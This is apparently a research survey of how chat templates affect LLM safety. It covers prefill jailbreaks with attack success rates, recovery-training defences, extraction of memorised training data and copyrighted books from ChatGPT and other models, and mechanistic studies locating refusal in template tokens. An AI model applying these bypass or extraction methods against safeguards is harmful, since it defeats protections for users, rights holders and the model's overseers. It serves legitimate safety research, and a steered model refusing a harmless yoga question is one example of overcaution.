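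Bach, Nguyen and colleagues add in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they affect everything that follows. They then lowered the scores of tokens that the base model still preferred more strongly than the chat model did. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this cut the attack success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. This result is good evidence that the remaining similarity to the base model matters, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause, since the correction should work whatever produced the similarity.

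The first few tokens of an answer matter in fine-tuning too. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions for the early tokens changed most. When the training penalised large changes to its predictions for the first five tokens, the final attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning.

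### What the model still represents

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) points out that a prefill cannot make the model represent the request as harmless at the end of the prompt. A model of this kind processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its internal state at the end of the prompt is the same with or without a prefill.

Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read from that state whether a request was harmful. A prefill cut the refusal rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 100% to 3%. The probe's average harm score was 0.975 for the requests that the model now complied with, against 0.055 for harmless requests. The model's state still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this no longer led to a refusal.

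A test on a base model suggests why. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. The base model had no safety training to suppress, so most of the effect is probably ordinary text continuation. The detailed experiments mainly used very small models, but refusals also fell at 7 billion parameters (from 98% to 24%) and at 14 billion (from 100% to 15%).

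### The same words before and after the markers

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared prefills with the same words in the user's message. If s is the added text, the two layouts are

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ s ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

The two differ only in the position of s. The tests covered 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and five sets of harmful requests. Placing the more forceful version of s at the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 5.0 percentage points when models answered directly and by 2.8 points when they reasoned first. Placing the same text at the start of the answer raised it by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. In the most extreme case, a prefill raised Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct's ASR from 0.6% to 96.5%.

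Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Safety data contains many harmful requests in the user's field, so models learn to judge text there. The loss trains them to produce the text in the assistant's field, and they are rarely trained to question it. The paper also gives a short mathematical argument that prefills should be more effective, but most of that conclusion is already contained in the assumption that nearly all of the model's attention goes to the most recent tokens.

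Results for commercial models varied widely. On AdvBench, a prefill raised the attack success rate from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.8% to 83.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefills at the time, but its rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, but this result is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues sent the prefill as an assistant message, and a service may treat such a message as finished instead of letting the model continue it.

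The low figure for Claude suggests that a model can learn to resist a short prefill, but longer ones may still work. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue less than a quarter of the time when they supplied 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

### Fifty open-weight models

The largest study of prefills, by Struppek and colleagues, covers 50 configurations of open-weight models from six providers. It uses the 179 requests in ClearHarm, a set that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study used 23 prefill strategies with five variants of each, so every request had 115 chances to succeed.

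Two judge models scored the answers. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much practical help an answer gave, from 0 to 5, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or not. An attempt counted as successful only if the rating was at least 4 and the label was "harmful". Neither judge received the prefill, so its wording could not make an otherwise harmless answer look harmful.

Struppek and colleagues report two attack success rates (ASRs). The best-strategy ASR is the success rate of the most successful strategy, where a strategy succeeds on a request if any of its five variants does. It was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and gpt-oss-120b, but only about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The any-strategy ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts works. It was close to 100% for nearly every model, but 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

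So many attempts would produce a high number even if each were weak. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 115 would be

1 − 0.98¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.90

More attempts still raise the figure, even though real attempts are not independent because some requests are easier than others. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. They divided these answers into 23 groups of five and scored them in the same way, which corrects both for the number of attempts and for picking the best of 23 results.

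In this baseline, with no prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so most of its any-strategy ASR comes from repeated attempts. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models had the lowest baseline rates, so prefills account for much more of their results.

Larger models were no safer. The any-strategy ASR was similar across sizes in most families, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models it rose with size. Nearly all models scored close to 100% on this measure, which makes differences between them hard to detect, but Li and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from size using other requests and a different scoring method.

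Prefills can make a model less capable, depending on whether it still gets to reason. The main tests of gpt-oss-120b placed the prefill in the final answer and skipped the reasoning, which lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by between 10 and 54 percentage points from its normal 96.2%. A prefill designed for this model lowered the score by only 4.8 points and still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.2%. The Qwen3-Next models kept their reasoning, and their scores on the same test fell little or not at all with most strategies.

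Struppek and colleagues also compared the harmful prefilled answers with answers from copies of the models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2, judging clarity, completeness and depth, chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited model's answer in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and most requests asked for general information, so the study is weaker evidence about difficult technical help.

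### Reasoning models

With a reasoning model, the user can prefill the start of the reasoning or the start of the final answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly prefilled the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking often wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The study counts this as a successful attack, which makes sense for open-weight models because the user can read the reasoning. On a service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal.

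For gpt-oss-120b, prefills in the reasoning had an any-strategy ASR of 25%, while prefills in the final answer, with the reasoning skipped, reached at least 99%. Li and colleagues also found that the same model was more vulnerable when it did not reason. With their stronger prefill, its ASR on AdvBench was 0% with reasoning and 35.2% without.

Reasoning does not make models safer in every setting. Without a prefill, four models whose reasoning can be turned on or off produced harmful text for an average of 16.3% of SorryBench requests with reasoning on and 9.3% with it off. Part of this gap comes from counting harmful reasoning that ended in a refusal. The rate with reasoning on was 10.8% when only final answers were counted.

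Reasoning helps against prefills because it gives the model room to reconsider, but the model often continues in the direction the prefill sets. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request. The safest model in one DeepSeek series gave safe answers 72.2% of the time on its own, but only 35.1% of the time when it continued from the least safe model's reasoning. The least safe model improved from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the safest model's reasoning.

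### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed training on the situation that ordinary data leaves out. Each safety recovery example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and the training lowers

−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. In the rest, k is a random number from 1 to 100, so the text breaks off a harmful answer partway through and starts to refuse, which no human writer would naturally do. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless requests and the original model's answers to them. The table gives the ASR in per cent for prefills of different lengths.

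| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The training also helped against attacks that use no prefill. One such attack generates answers under many different sampling settings until an answer happens not to begin with the usual refusal. Its success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. General helpfulness dropped slightly, with the share of answers judged better than those of an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

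Recovery training is less effective against much longer prefills. Zhang and colleagues supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer to Gemma 2 9B and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. The original model refused in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets. A version with recovery training refused in 47% to 61%, a large improvement but far from the near-complete protection in the table. The training examples used by Qi and colleagues never went past 100 tokens, so the model may have learned to recover only up to roughly that depth.

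Yuan and colleagues extended the idea to every position. Besides recovery examples with prefixes of random length, their method adds a term that rewards starting a refusal after each token of the harmful answer:

−Σₜ log P(refusal token | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

One test uses no prefill and sends the request as a raw prompt. On Llama 3 70B, human reviewers found an ASR of 95.0% after ordinary safety training, 25.0% after training on recovery examples and 4.0% with the new method. Recovery training therefore helps even without a template, probably because a model that has learned to refuse at any point relies less on the start of the assistant's turn as a cue. On the official Llama 3 70B Instruct, the new method cut the average ASR across all attacks from 34.9% to 2.2%, while the average score on three usefulness tests fell by about two points.

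Peng and colleagues adapted recovery training to reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, they started the model's reasoning with unsafe text from another model on some harmful requests, and with text that argued for refusing on some harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to go against the opening to score well. In the table, DeepSeek-Llama 8B is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and all figures are percentages.

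| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | Safe answers, no prefill | Safe answers, unsafe reasoning supplied | Helpful answers to harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| With misleading openings | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adding misleading openings, unsafe ones for harmful requests and overcautious ones for harmless requests, avoided this without lowering mathematics scores. However, when every harmful request in training came with an unsafe opening, the model became worse at starting safe reasoning by itself. After three rounds of attempts to restart the reasoning, 97.4% of answers were still safe. These tests all put the supplied text in the reasoning, so they do not show how the model would respond to a prefill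 in its final answer.

Researchers have since combined recovery examples with other techniques. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also switches off the model's internal refusal direction at random during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision near the start of the answer but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request. No method is clearly best yet. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that no single method spread refusal across many components, preserved general ability and also left the behaviour easy to correct.

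Another defence uses the template itself, without changing the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if it were starting a new reply. In one version of their defence, software copies the conversation at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, adds the opening tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model refuses in the copy, the software stops the original answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens.

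Another version skips the extra text and applies a linear probe to the model's internal state at the inserted tokens. It stopped nearly all harmful answers with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, including on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused in its written output. Either check can protect a hosted service, but both run in software outside the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out.

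## How the chat format hides memorised training data

Like refusal, chat models' tendency not to recite long passages from their training data depends on the chat format. ChatGPT in 2023 had memorised such passages even though it seldom recited them, so a developer would have been wrong to infer from its replies that the passages were not in the model.

### Measuring memorisation in a base model

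A model has memorised a passage if it gives that exact passage a higher probability than its general knowledge of language can explain. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from extraction, in which the model reproduces the memorised text. A model can memorise a passage without reliably producing it in response to any prompt.

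The standard test for memorisation needs a document from the model's training data. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens and split them into the first 50, d, and the next 50, c. The model passes if, given d, it generates c exactly. The probability of a match, P(c | d), is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens in c. If the software always picks the most likely token, the result is either yes or no.

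A test for memorisation needs a long continuation because a good model can guess a short one. Cooper and colleagues tested the base model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written after the training data ended. With 10-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore text the model could predict without having memorised it. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

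Even on a base model, this test misses some memorised text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared it with a simpler search. They generated several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B and looked for training passages among them. The test had missed about a quarter of the passages they found, while the search found only about a third of the passages the test had identified.

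### Why the test fails on a chat model

On a chat model, the opening of the document goes into the user's field, and software adds the usual markers:

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ d ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

The end marker e cuts off the document d, and the model starts generating after r₂ instead of directly after d. The most likely output is therefore a reply to someone who has sent a fragment of text. The test measures the probability of the document's continuation c after this whole sequence. Even if that probability is low, P(c | d) can still be high.

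Fine-tuning adds a second obstacle, because the model may not continue the text even when asked. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT received the start of a passage about the BBC that broke off just before the number of staff. It replied that the user had not provided complete information. The researchers later showed that the model had memorised the passage.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues studied gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers combined four public datasets into 9 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. They counted output as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched this text word for word. They chose this length after checking news articles written after one of the datasets was complete. Apart from direct quotations, no article shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the dataset,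 and they doubled that number to be safe.

As long as the chat model behaved as an assistant, it seemed to leak almost no training data. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, 0.02% were part of a match. The rate was 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a small base model, and 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is related to the chat model but continues text without a conversation format.

The researchers then found a type of prompt that made the chat model stop acting as an assistant and produce other text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data, which the model now emitted about 150 times as often as before. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including computer code and complete poems. The longest was over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and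 email addresses.

The automatic check probably missed many matches. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, while the automatic check found only 70 of the same 494 in its 9-terabyte collection. Part of the difference is because the manual search also accepted near-exact matches.

The chat template stayed in place throughout this attack, because the prompts reached the model as ordinary user messages. The template's markers therefore help hide memorised text only while the model responds to them by acting as an assistant. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the prompts worked like the token that separates documents in pre-training, which a model learns to treat as a signal to ignore everything before it. In LLaMA 7B, similar input pushed the model's internal state towards the one produced by its start-of-document token. But LLaMA did not then emit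 training data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as violations of its terms of service. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* noted that the researchers had worked with OpenAI on a fix, but The Decoder's reporter could still trigger the behaviour through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

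*Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, a post for general readers, distinguishes between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. Blocking one type of prompt patches the exploit but leaves the memorised text in the weights. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two attacks that undo a model's alignment and recover thousands of training examples.

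### Does low leakage mean little memorisation?

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested this directly, using passages that the chat model had already reproduced and must therefore have memorised. They took the 1,000 longest, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest in the normal chat format. The model completed 3.5% exactly and came close on another 4%. Its sibling model without a conversation format completed 75% of the same passages exactly. Testing only the chat model in this way would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages it had memorised.

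The two models probably differ in their fine-tuning data as well as their format, so the template may not explain the whole gap. But the result is enough to show that low leakage does not imply little memorisation. Cooper and colleagues argue that, in general, a failed attempt to extract text is "not evidence against memorization", because a different prompt might still extract it.

The chat format may not explain all of the difference in leakage between ordinary use and memorisation tests. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three base models, which have no chat training that could hide memorised text. The longest stretch of training text in an output averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the start of a training document, and 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was ordinary sentences. Some of the low leakage in chat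 may therefore occur because few users type the opening of a training document.

Removing the prompt altogether, by contrast, led the models to reproduce about as much training text as they did when given the start of a document, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Most of the reproduced text was material that occurs many times in the data, such as software licences, code and page templates.

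### Newer chat models

Later chat models also contain long memorised passages, and some produce them readily. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book when asked directly, producing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first declined. After a jailbreak, an attack that gets around a model's safeguards, Claude produced 95.8% of the novel, but GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, having produced 4.0%.

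These percentages count only long stretches of nearly exact text, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. They are also the highest results, and most experiments across eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Because the settings differed between models, the figures can't be used to rank the four models by risk. Ahmed and colleagues informed the providers in September 2025, and 90 days later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

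In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) further fine-tuned chat models to turn plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on books left out of that training. The unmodified GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row, but the fine-tuned models reproduced single runs of more than 460 words.

The same books were compared at three stages of Llama 3.1 405B's training. Coverage, the share of a book's words that appear in at least one matching run, reached 92.0% for the base model. It fell to 10.5–24.5% after chat training, then rose to 49.7–80.3% after further fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami.

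Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the coverage figures are invalid. A run of five words counts as a match, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The model gets 100 attempts at each excerpt, and a match anywhere in the book counts. The plot summaries also follow the order of the original sentences and may reveal some of the wording.

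The study's breakdown supports the objection about length. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the covered words came from runs of only five to nine words. Liu and colleagues report two checks against unrelated books, which put the rate of chance matches well below their results. But these checks don't measure how much of a book's wording a model could guess from its summary. A better control would be a book published after the model's training and summarised in the same way.

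Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. The long runs are therefore good evidence that memorised text survives chat training, but the coverage percentages don't reliably measure how much of it survives.

### What matters for a deployed service

A provider could reasonably reply that, for ordinary users, only leakage in chat matters, because customers use its service only through the chat format. By Cooper and colleagues' test, the base model Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The weakest passages that count as memorised in such tests can have a probability of around 10⁻²¹ per attempt, so a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Such passages are in the model in a statistical sense, but they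 pose no practical risk of leaking.

The reply is weaker against determined users. The 2023 and 2025 attacks both went through the providers' own services, with the chat format in place. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which changes its weights. Cooper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles.

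Text that a model has memorised may matter under copyright law even if nobody extracts it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. Testing only the chat service can't settle whether a model contains such text. In their post on ChatGPT, the 2023 researchers recommend testing both the base model and the finished product.

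### When the template brings training data out

The template can also have the opposite effect. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 Instruct only b ⊕ r₁, the opening of the user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible user request. They generated 4 million requests this way, along with answers. In the set from the larger of their two models, more than half of the requests were for information, and others were for things like advice, creative writing or help with mathematics.

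Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on models fine-tuned with loss masking. It is odd that it works so well, because this fine-tuning doesn't directly train a model to write requests. They suggest that the models keep some implicit memory of the requests they have seen, but they leave open why the method works.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised training data in the outputs of OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public. They compared the wording of 100,000 outputs with these examples and found almost no close matches. They then used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One output had the same arithmetic problem and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. Its embedding similarity was 0.986 out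 of 1, but its wording similarity was only 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a match. They estimate that comparing wording undercounts such cases at least tenfold.

Adding the user marker to a prompt that contained only a start-of-text token modestly raised the average similarity between an output and its closest training example, from 0.857 to 0.892. High similarity does not prove memorisation, because a model that had learned only the general style of its fine-tuning data would also write problems that resemble some of the 939,000 examples. Comparing the outputs with similar examples that the model had never seen would help to distinguish memorisation from learned style.

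Exact copies are stronger evidence. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public questions, reproduced some of those questions word for word when given the opening of its template. This is surprising because the training rewards good answers and never requires the model to write the question. Yet it raised the probability of some training questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

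The recovered data can be useful without being exact. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated examples filtered by another model. The resulting model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a version trained on the original data scored 73.8%. It did much worse on a test of following precise instructions, scoring 50.3% against 66.2%. A competitor with access to the weights could therefore recover much of the value of a private fine-tuning dataset. This is harder on hosted services, because customers normally can't send the template's opening alone.

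## Where in the prompt the decision to refuse is formed

Removing the chat template makes models refuse less often, but this does not show which template tokens matter or how the model uses them. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal states to find out. They propose that aligned models base their refusals mainly on information gathered in the template region, the few tokens between the user's message and the answer. They call this template-anchored safety alignment and suspect that it is an unintended shortcut learned during safety training.

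### Why the tokens after the message matter

Causal attention means that the model processes each token in the prompt b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ using only that token and the ones before it. The model's internal states at the first b, at r₁ and at any system message before m are therefore the same whether m asks for a cake recipe or a weapon.

The tokens e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ are also the same in every prompt, but they come after m, so their internal states can carry information about m. In Llama 3 there are five of these tokens. If their states differ between two prompts with the same template and system message, the difference must come from the user's message.

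Leong and colleagues studied six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. For the analysis, they paired harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with harmless instructions from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset. Both requests in a pair had the same number of tokens, so length could not explain differences in the results. They used HarmBench requests to test whether the models still refused.

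### Attention moves away from the request

An attention head is a component that lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. It gives each of them a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let Aⱼ(i) be the weight that the last token of prompt j gives to token i. For a region R of the prompt and N prompts, the average attention is

α(R) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ Aⱼ(i), with i running over the tokens in R

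and the attention shift is

δ(R) = α(R) on harmful prompts − α(R) on harmless prompts

Leong and colleagues calculated the shift in attention for every head. The largest shifts tended to be towards the template and away from the request. In one head of Llama 3 8B, the last token attended mostly to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the role name "assistant" when the request was harmful.

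In Llama 3 8B, attention to the request fell by 0.050 on average across heads, and attention to the template region rose by 0.045. Llama 2 fits the hypothesis less well. Its attention to the request fell by 0.178, but its attention to the template region rose by only 0.025, and its attention to the first token of the prompt rose by 0.150. Attention heads often attend to the first token when there is nothing useful for them to retrieve, so many of Llama 2's heads may simply have stopped attending to the request.

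Attention weights are also limited as evidence, because a head can attend to a token without changing the answer.

### Swapping internal states between two requests

Activation patching tests whether a part of the internal state actually affects the output. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one part of the state from the second run into the first, and see how the output changes. If C(x) measures how likely the model is to comply with request x, the indirect effect of a part s is

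IE = C(x with s taken from x′) − C(x)

In an example pair from Leong and colleagues, x asks how to make a bomb and x′ asks how to read a book. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 0.02 for the bomb request and 0.98 for the book request. If copying the template region's state from the book request raises C on the bomb request to 0.74, the indirect effect is 0.72. Dividing this by the gap of 0.96 between the two requests gives a normalised effect of 0.75. If copying the state at the words of the request raises C only to 0.07, the normalised effect is about 0.05. With these two results, the model would be relying mostly on the template region.

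Judging a full answer for every head would take too long, so Leong and colleagues used a linear probe as a stand-in for C. They averaged the last token's final-layer state over the harmless requests, subtracted the average over the harmful ones, and scored each new state by how far it lay along the resulting direction. In cross-validation, the probe classified 98.7% of cases correctly.

They then changed what the last token could read from earlier positions. Each selected head received the harmless request's information from either the template region or the request itself. They patched the heads cumulatively, in order of importance. Patching the template region in a few heads moved the score far towards compliance. Patching the request had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained even as more heads were patched.

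A further test used complete answers to HarmBench requests. Replacing the template region's information during generation raised the attack success rate to about the level of three known jailbreaks or higher, without changing the text of the request. On the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the jailbreaks best, the intervention worked notably better than all three. It requires access to the model's weights.

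The patch probably replaces more than a safety signal. One patched answer from Llama 3 8B opened with "A simple math problem!" and then complied with a harmful request. That opening presumably came from the harmless request that supplied the patch, so the template region also seems to carry information about a request's subject.

### Reading harmfulness across layers and positions

Leong and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each layer and template position of Llama 3 8B. Each probe classified a state as harmful or harmless, with the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two groups. They measured how often the probes classified jailbreak prompts as harmful.

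When a jailbreak failed, this share started low and rose sharply in the middle layers at the last few template positions, to near the level for undisguised harmful requests. It rose only modestly when a jailbreak succeeded, and was lower at every template position. A successful attack therefore seems to disrupt the signal before the model writes the first word of its answer.

Probes from the middle layers could also recognise harmful text within the first 50 tokens of an answer. Leong and colleagues used this to carry the safety signal beyond the template region. If h is the internal state at a token of the answer and d is the direction from harmless to harmful, their method replaces

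h with h + αd whenever h · d > λ

Here α is the strength of the intervention and λ is the threshold. Strengthening the signal for harm makes the model more likely to refuse. The table gives the ASR in per cent for three attacks: AIM, a fixed role-play prompt; AmpleGCG, which adds generated text to the request; and PAIR, which has another model rewrite the request.

| Model | Attack | Without the intervention | With it |
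|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6 | 16.2 |

The reductions are large, but Leong and colleagues selected the probes using harmful answers produced by PAIR and AmpleGCG. AIM is the only attack tested that played no part in this selection, and it never worked on Llama 3 even without the intervention. They also report no refusal rates for harmless requests, which the intervention could easily raise. They present the intervention as a proof of concept that leaves the learned shortcut in the weights.

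### How much of this does the architecture force?

The last token of a chat prompt always belongs to the template, and the model computes the first token of its answer from the state at that position. Anything in the request that affects this first token must therefore also affect that state. Even a model with perfectly robust refusals would have different states there for harmful and harmless requests, so finding such a difference is not evidence of a shortcut.

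The comparison of regions avoids this problem because Leong and colleagues never patched the last token. Llama 3's architecture lets the last token get information directly from the request or through the four template tokens before it. The patching results show that most of the effect comes through those template tokens, so training must have made that route dominant.

The patching result is not fully independent of the attention result. A head multiplies the information from each token by that token's attention weight, and the patch changed the information but kept the weights from the harmful request. Those weights had already shifted away from the request, so changing the information there was bound to have less effect.

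The preference for template tokens may not be specific to safety either. These tokens are a convenient place to collect information about any request, and the stray remark about a maths problem suggests that models use them this way. A useful control would be to patch the same regions and measure something unrelated to safety, such as the language or topic of the answer.

Models also seem to differ in how much they rely on the earlier template tokens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to refusal in Qwen 1.8B Chat. At the last token, these heads normally attended to the request itself, so information from the request can reach that token without passing through the earlier template tokens. This is one small model, and it was not among the six that Leong and colleagues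 studied.

Attention is also only part of the computation. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training to see which weights transferred refusals. In two pairs of models, most of the effect came from the layers that process each token separately, not from attention. Patching attention can show where the information comes from, but other components may turn it into a refusal.

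It is also unclear whether the markers themselves matter or only their position after the request. In a case study on Gemma 2 2B, Leong and colleagues ended a harmful and a harmless request with the same quotation mark. The mark behaved like an extra template token and carried much of the signal. An ordinary token can apparently carry it if the token has little meaning of its own, although the study used only one pair of requests.

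Zhang and colleagues, whose defence inserts template tokens into the middle of an answer, found that the choice of token matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe separated harmful from harmless conversations best when it read the model's state at the inserted role name, and much less well at an inserted line break. Across several model families, including gpt-oss, probes on the tokens that open an assistant's turn were more than 99.5% accurate and did better than probes on the last token of the answer. Other tokens can therefore collect some of the signal, but the markers used in safety training collect it far more reliably.

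### A single direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues approached refusal from another angle, by asking what form it takes inside a model. An internal state is a long list of numbers and can be treated as a point in space. For each layer and each template position after the user's message, they calculated

r = mean state on harmful requests − mean state on harmless requests

The researchers tested all these candidate directions on separate requests and kept the most effective one for each of 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along this direction from every internal state stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, while adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

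This fits template-anchored alignment but does not confirm it. Arditi and colleagues looked for candidate directions only in the template region, and they removed the chosen direction at every position in the text. Their experiment therefore shows that the direction controls refusal, but it does not show where in the prompt the model decides to refuse.

The direction does not explain every refusal either. After a permanent version of the edit, Llama 2 7B's refusals still depended heavily on whether the prompt included the model's default system message. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 79.9% without the message and 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the rate was 74.8% without its default message and 79.2% with it. Llama 2's message contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that its wording alone does not account for the difference.

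*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering a model along any of these 11 directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction therefore describes well how to change refusal behaviour, but it simplifies how models represent refusal.

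### Recognising harm and refusing it

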